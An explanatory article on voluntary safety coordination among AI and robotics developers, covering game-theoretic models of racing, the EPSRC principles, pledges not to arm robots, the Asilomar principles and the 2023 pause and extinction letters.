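# Voluntary coordination among AI and robotics developers on safety

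## What coordination between AI developers means and why it is difficult

Voluntary coordination on safety means that people and companies building AI systems and robots try to agree on how to build them safely, with no law forcing them to. Researchers, robot makers and AI companies have been trying this for about two decades. They have written shared principles, signed open letters, founded industry bodies, made joint promises to governments, tested each other's models and, in 2026, talked about slowing down together.

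Coordination here means that developers adjust what they do in response to what other developers do or promise. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep, and a company can make one alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, promised that Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators, outside experts who have lasting, employee-like access to a company and check its safety practice. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, then said that OpenAI would do the same, as Business Standard reported in *From AI race to AI brakes*. Amodei's promise was already a voluntary commitment, and Altman's response made it a case of coordination too.

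Companies that coordinate on safety can still compete on everything else. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, count a company as cooperating if it maintains an acceptable level of spending on safety, security and the study of social effects, even if it also tries to build a better product than its competitors. Limiting coordination to safety matters because the public often benefits when competitors fail to agree. A price war hurts every company in it but helps their customers. Antitrust law exists partly to preserve this kind of competition, by forbidding competitors from agreeing to limit it. Competing by cutting safety work is different because it also harms people who are neither competitors nor customers.

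### Five forms of coordination

Shared principles are the least demanding form of coordination. Developers sign the same statement of aims, such as that robots should not injure people, and each decides for itself what the statement requires. A company can usually sign without immediately changing anything it does.

Sharing information requires somewhat more sacrifice. A developer that discovers a way to trick its model into giving dangerous instructions might warn its rivals, whose models may well have the same weakness. The warning embarrasses the developer and sometimes reveals technical secrets, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors.

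Companies begin to give up some freedom to make their own decisions when they adopt common standards. Many of the arguments about standards concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, called frontier developers. A frontier developer may have a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires additional safeguards when models reach specified levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That policy binds only Anthropic, while a common standard would need several companies to agree on the same tests and thresholds, and any company that fell short would have to spend money or hold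 back a product. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-wide body for this purpose, which would test frontier models before release, Business Standard reported.

Mutual testing is more intrusive because a developer gives a competitor access to its model to look for faults. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has argued for a version in which rivals review each other's models before release. A company would then have to show an unfinished product to the people who would gain most from its failure. An external audit avoids this problem because an independent party checks whether the company is following its policy or keeping its promise.

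Joint restraint on speed is the most demanding form of coordination, because the companies compete on speed. The mildest version is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says explicitly that pacing would not halt training. Companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. A full pause would go further. Open-weight models make any such agreement harder to maintain. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of these models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so a developer that has released one cannot slow what others do with it.

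The order is only rough. A standard that forbids release until testers stop finding serious faults could delay a company more than a mild pacing agreement would.

### Why a promise may change nothing

In most industries, a company that sells dangerous products loses customers, pays damages and gets into trouble with regulators. Askell and colleagues argue that AI companies have the same incentives in weaker form. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, even its developers find this hard to measure, and much of the harm can fall on people who never bought anything. The first company to market may also secure data, talented staff and customers who later find it hard to switch. If one company cuts its testing to get ahead, the others have a reason to cut theirs. Drug companies also profit from speed, but regulation and liability already require a minimum level of safety from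 them. The argument depends on an advantage in being first, which Askell and colleagues concede may be weak in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader and avoid its mistakes.

The problem is easiest to see with two developers, A and B. Each has to choose between being careful (testing thoroughly and delaying a release when the tests go badly) and being fast. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each developer, counting everything it cares about.

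| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. Going fast is one point better for A in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call going fast a dominant choice, meaning one that is better whatever the other side does.

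If the two companies talk beforehand and promise each other to be careful, the payoffs in the table stay the same. If A believes B, it can get 4 instead of 3 by breaking its own promise, and if it doesn't, it can avoid getting 0 by going fast. Even complete trust therefore gives A no reason to be careful. Inspection helps only if companies caught going fast are penalized. A penalty worth more than one point would be enough, because a company going fast would then get less than 3 against a careful rival and less than 0 against a fast one.

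Real companies deal with each other repeatedly. A developer that cheats this year can expect its rivals to stop cooperating next year, which makes cheating less attractive. Askell and colleagues therefore think that single-round games make the situation look worse than it is. Repeated interaction also makes inspection useful, because developers can retaliate only against cheating they detect. But Askell and colleagues add a qualification that has since become important. If AI progress is so fast that one lead could settle the contest, developers may in effect be playing a single round.

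### When the fast developer also gets hurt

Suppose that a developer racing ahead alone runs a real risk of a serious accident that would hurt it too. The developer might lose its customers, face ruinous lawsuits, or be caught in a disaster large enough to harm everyone. Its payoff for racing alone then falls from 4 to 2, while all other payoffs stay the same.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
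| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does best by matching B. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 2 by being fast, and if B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. So there are two stable outcomes, both careful or both fast, where neither company can gain by switching alone. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Some writers call it a trust dilemma.

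How confident must A be before caution pays? Let *p* be the probability that B will be careful, as A sees it.

- Being careful gives A an average of 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*.
- Going fast gives A an average of 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

Caution is the better choice when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation compares 3*p* with 1 + 3*p*, so going fast is always one point better, however much A trusts B.

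The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs. If a company that is careful while its rival is fast got 0.5 instead of 0, a probability above one third would be enough. This method comes from Askell and colleagues, who list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a better result when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for the company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for the company that is fast alone, and a worse result when everyone is fast. Amodei's hopes rest partly on the loss to the company that is careful alone being smaller. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that recruits often chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and told the companies they had turned down, which made those companies more interested in the practice. If that is how the market for talent works, a developer that is careful alone gets more than 0. However,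 the evidence is his own recollection, and he has an interest in promoting Anthropic.

In a stag hunt, a promise of caution can help, but only to a limited extent, because even a developer that intends to go fast has a reason to make one. It gets 2 against a careful rival and only 1 against a fast one. B's promise alone should therefore not raise A's confidence that B will be careful by much. A reliable report from someone inside B's offices should raise it more, and if A's confidence rises above one half, caution becomes A's best choice without any fine or court. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, makes a similar practical argument that companies will find it easier to set standards together if permanent evaluators can verify compliance.

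### Which game are developers playing?

Much of the dispute about voluntary coordination is about which of these tables describes AI development. In a prisoner's dilemma, promises need to be backed by penalties, most obviously from governments, whereas trust and checking may be enough in a stag hunt.

People inside the companies describe the pressure in terms that fit both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Leo Gao of OpenAI said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*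 (2026), but reluctance to be the only careful company is also rational in a stag hunt. The two games differ in how a company would behave if it knew that its rivals were being careful.

Some developers have made statements that suggest a stag hunt. Anthropic has said it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and security. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These statements are weak evidence because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also does better when its rivals hold back, so it would have reason to say the same.

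Researchers have had the same argument about rival states, and small changes in their assumptions matter a good deal. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs. They argue that winning a race to human-level AI is worth less, and a mutual race is more dangerous, than advocates of racing believe. In their revised table, a state gets 3 if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 0 if only its rival races and 1 if both race. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would do better to race. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, but for trust in a rival to give a state a reason to hold back, that order would have to put racing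 alone below mutual restraint instead of level with it.

Racing could be worse than pausing if an accident would do enough harm. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that two states both race when they think the harm from losing control of AI would be small compared with the prize for winning, and both pause when they think it would be far greater. For some levels of harm in between, each would pause if it could trust the other. In other cases the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, a possibility that the symmetrical tables above leave out. The exact boundaries between these outcomes depend on an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a comparable division for profit-seeking firms.

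There may even be little to coordinate about. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two fast players get 2 points each, while two careful players get 1 each. Mutual caution can be the better outcome only because the risk of an accident builds up over the whole race. Someone who thinks that risk is small will see a coordinated slowdown as a loss for everyone.

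The answer may also differ between forms of coordination. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a problem of settling on the same rule, such as which side of the road to drive on. The classification is not based on companies' behaviour, but it would explain why companies might readily agree on a common test and resist a common pace of development.

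Both tables are simplified in ways that make agreement look easier than it is. Askell and colleagues point out that caution comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without ever deciding to, and that rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word. There are also more than two developers. Suppose one fast rival is enough to cancel the benefit of caution, and A thinks each rival has an 80 per cent chance of being careful, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all are careful is about 51 per cent, just enough for A to be careful in the stag hunt above. With a fourth, it falls to 41 per cent, and A goes fast.

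Nobody can work out the true payoffs from a company's accounts, so the conduct of developers over the past two decades is better evidence than any table of payoffs. Meetings, signatures and published promises show what developers organised. It is harder to establish whether any of this changed their conduct, because a company that keeps a promise may have promised only what it was going to do anyway.

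## Shared principles and pledges in robotics

Robotics researchers began meeting to discuss the ethics of their field in 2004, largely because of what had happened in other sciences. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, the Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio (2005) wrote that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the consequences of their research only when dramatic events forced them to. By then the public in many countries was calling for strict controls or a complete halt. He took this as a reason for roboticists to start earlier.

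In January 2004 Veruggio's organisation, Scuola di Robotica, held a two-day symposium in Sanremo with a robotics laboratory from Pisa and a theological institute from Rome. Veruggio called the subject "roboethics", a new word at the time according to his and Operto's *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (2010). The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui identified three positions in the debate, including the view that robot builders do purely technical work and have no moral responsibility for it. A month later, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a World Robot Declaration that was more about promoting robots than restraining their development. They predicted that robots would be partners to human beings and wanted public organisations to start using them so that people would accept them more readily.

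The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded a workshop in Genoa in early 2006 that produced the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006). The roadmap, which had more than 50 contributors, is a preliminary classification of the ethical problems that robots, from surgical machines to toys, might raise within about a decade. Veruggio wrote that it could not be a declaration of principles because the workshop had no authority to draw one up. For military robots, the contributors recommended public debate, critical thinking among the scientists involved, and working groups on compliance with international rules, but they did not ask anyone to refuse to build weapons.

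### The EPSRC principles

British researchers went further in September 2010. Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, invited experts to a retreat on robotics, and 14 of them wrote a set of rules that the EPSRC put online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published the rules in a journal. Most of the 14 were academics, in fields from computer science to law and the performing arts, and one worked for a robotics company. In paraphrase, the five principles are:

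1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. People are responsible for what robots do. They should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should design them to be safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured objects. Makers should not use an illusion of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to find out that they are dealing with a machine.
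5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues were partly answering the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose three laws require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. They object that a robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm. Their main objection is that the laws apply to robots, which are tools, when rules should apply to the people who design, sell and use them.

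Joanna Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, adds that a manufacturer might otherwise avoid liability by claiming that robots are a unique kind of thing. She points out that if an empty car hits a house, people can trace its owner from the number plate. Boden and colleagues suggest a similar system for robots, such as a register of responsible owners or an online licence naming both the maker and the buyer.

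According to Bryson's account of the retreat, the funders had not asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. Bryson also reports that the research council feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. One of the seven messages the group published with the principles was "Bad practice hurts us all". A robot maker that shares this worry has a reason to want rules for its competitors, since their scandals could ruin its market too. It has a weaker reason to follow the rules itself, because its competitors share the damage from its carelessness.

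The exception for national security was a compromise. According to Bryson, most of those present would have preferred a rule that robots should not be usable as tools for killing. But armed forces were already using robots as weapons, and the group became convinced that it would lose influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false. The group was stricter about civilian robots, deleting a phrase that would have let owners and manufacturers build in "self-defence" features, such as a taser to deter thieves.

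In April 2016 a British society for AI research held a workshop in Sheffield to review the principles. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that the workshop received 14 commentaries and that participants voted on 14 proposed amendments, additions or reflections, nine of which won a majority. They agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending through a thorough and inclusive process.

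Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, argued that the rules are unclear because they mix existing legal duties with new ethical demands, and a reader cannot tell which are which. Noel Sharkey (2017), in *Why robots should not be delegated with the decision to kill*, made a more basic objection to the exception for national security, on ethical, legal and other grounds.

The longest-running dispute is about whether robots are only tools. Tony Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, accepts that most current robots are little more than tools, but thinks the group overgeneralized from them to all robots. If a future robot could suffer, people who had learned to see it as a tool might not notice. He also doubts that making a robot's mechanical nature obvious will stop people growing attached to it, and cites reports of Japanese owners mourning their robot dogs. Prescott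 discloses that he is a director of a company developing companion robots, which a strict reading of the fourth principle might restrict.

Bryson replies that the principles are meant for products on sale now and do not settle what is possible. In her view, building a robot that can suffer would be as unethical as fitting a car with faulty brakes. She also points out that people feel for fictional characters without being deceived, so makers of companion robots probably do not need to deceive users either. Prescott makes a similar argument from fiction, that people can respond emotionally to a machine while knowing exactly what it is.

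They differ more on revision. Boden and colleagues called their rules a living document, whereas Bryson thinks policy documents should be hard to change and that any replacement should involve at least as much work by government and experts as the original did. The 2017 journal version did not change the principles.

### From principles to standards

Standards are supposed to turn broad aims such as transparency and safety into procedures, requirements and tests that engineers can use. In April 2016 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. Boden and colleagues say that it incorporates the EPSRC principles. Designers who follow it look for ethical hazards in the same way that they already look for physical ones. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), which describes the revised edition, includes psychological and social harms among these hazards.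 Bryson notes that the first edition listed deception as a hazard, even when it is unintentional. The designer of a care robot would therefore have to ask whether patients might mistake it for a friend, how much harm that could do and how to reduce the risk.

The IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, started a similar project in 2016 with *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations for autonomous systems. It followed this with its 7000 series of standards, including two from 2021. IEEE 7000 describes a process for finding and dealing with ethical concerns during design, and IEEE 7001 sets out testable levels of transparency. The same researchers often worked on several of these projects. Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Robot Ethics* lists lab members who serve on BSI's robot committee and in the IEEE initiative, and Alan Winfield, a leading figure at the lab, co-wrote the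 EPSRC principles.

The International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) robot standards deal mainly with physical danger. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots, such as machines that help people move about at home. Neither fully covers a humanoid robot in a warehouse. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a British manufacturing association's notice about a proposed new standard, explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 13482 does not apply in industry, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance. Balance is a serious safety problem because cutting the power, which makes many industrial machines safe, may cause a humanoid to fall on someone.

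Work on the missing standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. Novanta, a components company, belongs to the working group, where manufacturers and safety engineers argue over the wording. The text was still a committee draft in June 2026 and would be finished around mid-2028 on this timetable. Companies are shipping humanoids before the standard is finished. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree shipped more than 5,500 in 2025, according to its *Clarification Regarding Unitree's 2025 Sales Data* (2026).

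ISO cannot make anyone follow its standards, but others can press manufacturers to comply. A warehouse operator can write a standard into a purchase contract, so a manufacturer that ignores it loses the sale or breaks the contract. An insurer can charge more to cover a machine that does not comply, or refuse to cover it. After an accident, an injured worker's lawyer can use the standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

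Legislators can also build on standards. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, sets general safety requirements. If the European Commission has listed a standard under the regulation, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may prove safety in another way, but following the standard is usually easier. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a project notice from the German standards body, shows that work on a European version of the humanoid standard began in January 2026, which could eventually give the standard this legal effect. BS 8611 is harder to use this way because it is a guide that offers advice, while a buyer or a court needs a requirement that a robot can pass or fail.

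### Promises not to arm robots

Pledges about weapons are easier to check than most safety pledges because a gun on a robot is easy to see. The first large efforts concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the later Asilomar AI Principles, organised an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. In 2017, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies wrote to the United Nations asking governments to protect people from such weapons.

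Both letters asked governments to act but did not commit the signatories to anything. In a 2018 pledge, also organised by the institute, people and organisations including Google DeepMind promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. No one was responsible for checking that signatories kept this promise. The pledge also did not cover weapons that a person fires by remote control, which were the first problem for makers of robot dogs.

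In August 2022 Russian media showed a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, with a rocket launcher on its back. Unitree told the South China Morning Post that its products were for civilian use only and that it could not trace where this one came from, and it blamed resellers. On 6 October, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so (Fortune, 2022). The promise covered remotely operated robots as well as autonomous ones.

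The letter was the result of coordination among its signatories. Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), written by Open Robotics, describes a year of discussion with the other signatories. The signatories also called on everyone in robotics to make the same promise and on policymakers to prohibit misuse (Robotics and Automation News, 2022). Their motive was much like the one Bryson had described in Britain. Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, said in a statement quoted by The Robot Report that society would broadly accept the technology only if people knew they could trust it.

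However, the pledge may have changed little for some signatories. Boston Dynamics had long opposed arming its robots. *Not Weaponizing Robots* (Liarokapis, 2022) notes that the companies also said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The companies with the most to lose could choose not to sign. Ghost Robotics, an American military contractor that has exhibited a robot dog carrying a long-range weapon, was not among the six signatories.

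Unitree's robots soon appeared with weapons again. In May 2024, Janes reported, the Chinese army took two robot dogs, weighing about 15 and 50 kilograms, to an exercise with Cambodian forces. State television showed one with an automatic rifle on its back and Unitree's brand name clearly visible, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*. Unitree said it did not sell to the Chinese military, and the NZ Herald reported that nobody knew how the army had obtained the robot. Kharon, a firm that researches security risks in business, describes a later Chinese military video of a Unitree Go2 firing a rifle at a target.

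Threat Beat's *The hidden system turning Chinese tech companies into military suppliers* reports that Unitree robots carried rifles and rocket launchers at a training exercise in Chongqing in July 2025. The following month, Unitree repeated that it was a civilian company and said third parties had made all the military modifications. However, the German broadcaster DW found that one widely shared video of Unitree humanoids at shooting practice was made with AI.

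None of this proves that Unitree broke its promise. Proving that would require evidence that the company armed the robots itself or knowingly helped the army do so, and a brand name on a robot shows only who built it. But even if Unitree kept its promise, the letter clearly failed in its purpose of keeping weapons off its signatories' products.

Military and civilian robotics were never clearly separate. In August 2026, Michael Martina of Reuters reported claims by a former American defence official and three researchers that Unitree had based its most successful robot dogs on innovations funded by the US military.

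A manufacturer's control over resale depends heavily on what it sells and to whom. Boston Dynamics' terms of service forbid customers from fitting its robots with firearms, according to NewsX's *Chinese soldier walks robot dog amid rising Taiwan tensions*. Such terms are easiest to enforce when a company sells expensive machines directly to businesses it has checked. By contrast, Unitree's Go2 costs about $1,600, and anyone can buy the company's consumer robot dogs on Amazon. A contract with the first buyer does not normally bind later buyers, and an owner can bolt a rifle to the robot's back without the manufacturer's help.

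The register that Boden and colleagues proposed would make it easier to trace a robot through several owners if each sale were recorded. A manufacturer could also build in a way to disable its robots remotely, but a capable buyer might replace the software, and a Chinese company seems unlikely to disable robots that belong to the Chinese army. Tracing could still establish whether the army bought its robots from Unitree or from a reseller, a question on which the public now has only Unitree's account.

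## Conferences, principles and open letters by AI scientists

Margaret Boden, one of the 14 people who wrote the EPSRC principles, had earlier taken part in a panel on the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up the panel in 2008, when he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, most of them university researchers.

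The panel split into three groups, which looked at long-term fears about AI, nearer problems such as privacy and crime, and questions of law and ethics. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, chose it partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying DNA. But Horvitz and Selman (2009) stress in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* how different the situations were. The biologists had recently stopped some of their research and urgently needed to decide what to do next, whereas AI researchers were openly disappointed by their field's slow progress.

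Most of the panel doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. The panel's group on long-term fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, and wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems might do. AAAI had asked the panel to consider guidelines for research and policies to constrain autonomous systems, but the chairs' interim report of August 2009 proposed neither.

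The next steps were mostly further study. Horvitz thought many of the questions were too hard to settle in a single meeting, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a permanent programme. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a standing committee that would recruit a new panel every five years to assess the field and its effects on society.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

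In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a January 2015 conference, Selman recalled that the AAAI panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work.

The Future of Life Institute, founded the year before, held the conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with funding from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the three founders of DeepMind and both chairs of the AAAI panel among the members of the organising committee. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI at the end of that year, attended. The organisers kept journalists out and barred anyone from sharing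 a speaker's remarks without permission, so that participants could talk candidly.

The conference led to an open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which called for more research on making AI systems reliable and beneficial and came with a document listing possible projects. The letter had more than 70 signatories on 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the institute's website now shows 11,251. Signatories included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The letter did not ask anyone to build less or more slowly, so companies could support it without giving anything up.

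Four days later, Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk had attended the conference and signed the letter, so he may not have needed persuading, but the signatures let him present his donation as support for a mainstream scientific concern.

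Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that the institute had received almost 300 proposals and chosen 37 teams, which were to share about $7 million over three years. About $6 million of this came from Musk. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, added $1,186,000 because it thought the institute would otherwise have to reject good proposals. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped review the first round. The projects included work on how AI systems could learn what people want and explain their decisions, and on how people could keep control of weapons.

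Open Philanthropy described this as the first grant competition explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. However, it thought deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, was somewhat under-represented among the winners, possibly because some strong applicants withdrew over the small budgets. Even so, the research that the letter had asked for followed within months. That request was much easier to satisfy than a change in how companies compete, because it needed only a willing donor.

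### The Asilomar principles, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought academics and people from industry to Asilomar to find out whether they could agree on how AI should develop. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the resulting principles were written. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a draft list and revised it after surveying the participants. At the meeting, small groups rewrote the principles, added some and wrote competing versions of several. The organisers then asked all the participants which versions they supported. The final list had 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

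The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), called Race Avoidance, directly concerns coordination: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." In the game tables above, this corresponds to the outcome in which everyone is careful. The principle does not define corner-cutting, explain how one team would discover that another was doing it, or specify what the others should do then. The other principles are similarly broad. One requires strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve themselves rapidly, but does not specify them.

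The high threshold probably encouraged this vagueness. Slightly more than a tenth of the participants could keep a principle off the list, so the wording had to suit people who disagreed about many things. Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with a principle against assuming limits to what AI will be able to do, but he told the institute that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was much more worried about unemployment and terrorism.

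Gizmodo reported nearly 2,300 early endorsements of the Asilomar AI Principles, 880 of them from AI and robotics researchers, and the total is now 5,720. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution in the California Legislature, reproduces all 23 principles. Such a resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and does not oblige companies to do anything.

### Letters to the developers

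Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March, quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care. In it, the institute said that this was not happening and asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier.

The letter called for a six-month pause that would be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", so that no company would have to stop alone. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter said, governments should impose one. It also cited OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used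 for new models, and said that this point had come. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that companies could continue other AI research and keep selling existing products.

The pause letter had more than 1,100 signatories at the start, including Musk and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture (Fortune, 2023), and eventually more than 31,000. No laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended. A year after the letter, one of the institute's founders reviewed the campaign in *The Pause Letter* and wrote that the companies had if anything sped up (Aguirre, 2024).

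A company could consistently want everyone to pause and still refuse to fall behind if others did not. The letter could not resolve this difficulty because it gave companies no way to make a formal conditional promise, such as agreeing to stop on a certain date if four named rivals did the same. There was also no inspector to confirm that the rivals had stopped. Each company could therefore ignore the letter without breaking a promise.

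Aguirre pointed to government action as a more encouraging result. In the year after the letter, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety in Britain, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. The letter made a pause a subject of public debate, which may have contributed to these measures. It is hard to say how much, because the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT, released four months before the letter, had already made AI a political issue. Aguirre, an organiser of the largest appeal for a voluntary pause, concluded that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside".

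In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no specific measures. Its signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran three of the leading developers; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers; and professors from Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers confirmed each signature by email or in person, and that no leaders from Meta had signed.

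The preamble to the short text, quoted by AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted the text to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared these concerns. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

Common knowledge can matter a great deal in a stag hunt, where two developers may race only because each wrongly believes that the other wants to win at any cost. A public statement that raised A's estimate of the chance that B would be careful from 40 to 55 per cent would take A past the threshold of one half worked out earlier, but the same statement would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

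Even in a stag hunt, where each developer would cooperate if it expected the others to, the value of a signature depends on what it reveals about the signer. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement saying that they took the risk of extinction seriously. They did not say that they would delay a model because of it, and all three companies went on to train more capable ones. Their signatures were therefore better evidence of what they believed than of how they would behave. Open letters also give no one the power to inspect or fine signatories. Most people sign as individuals, and an engineer cannot make commitments on an employer's behalf.

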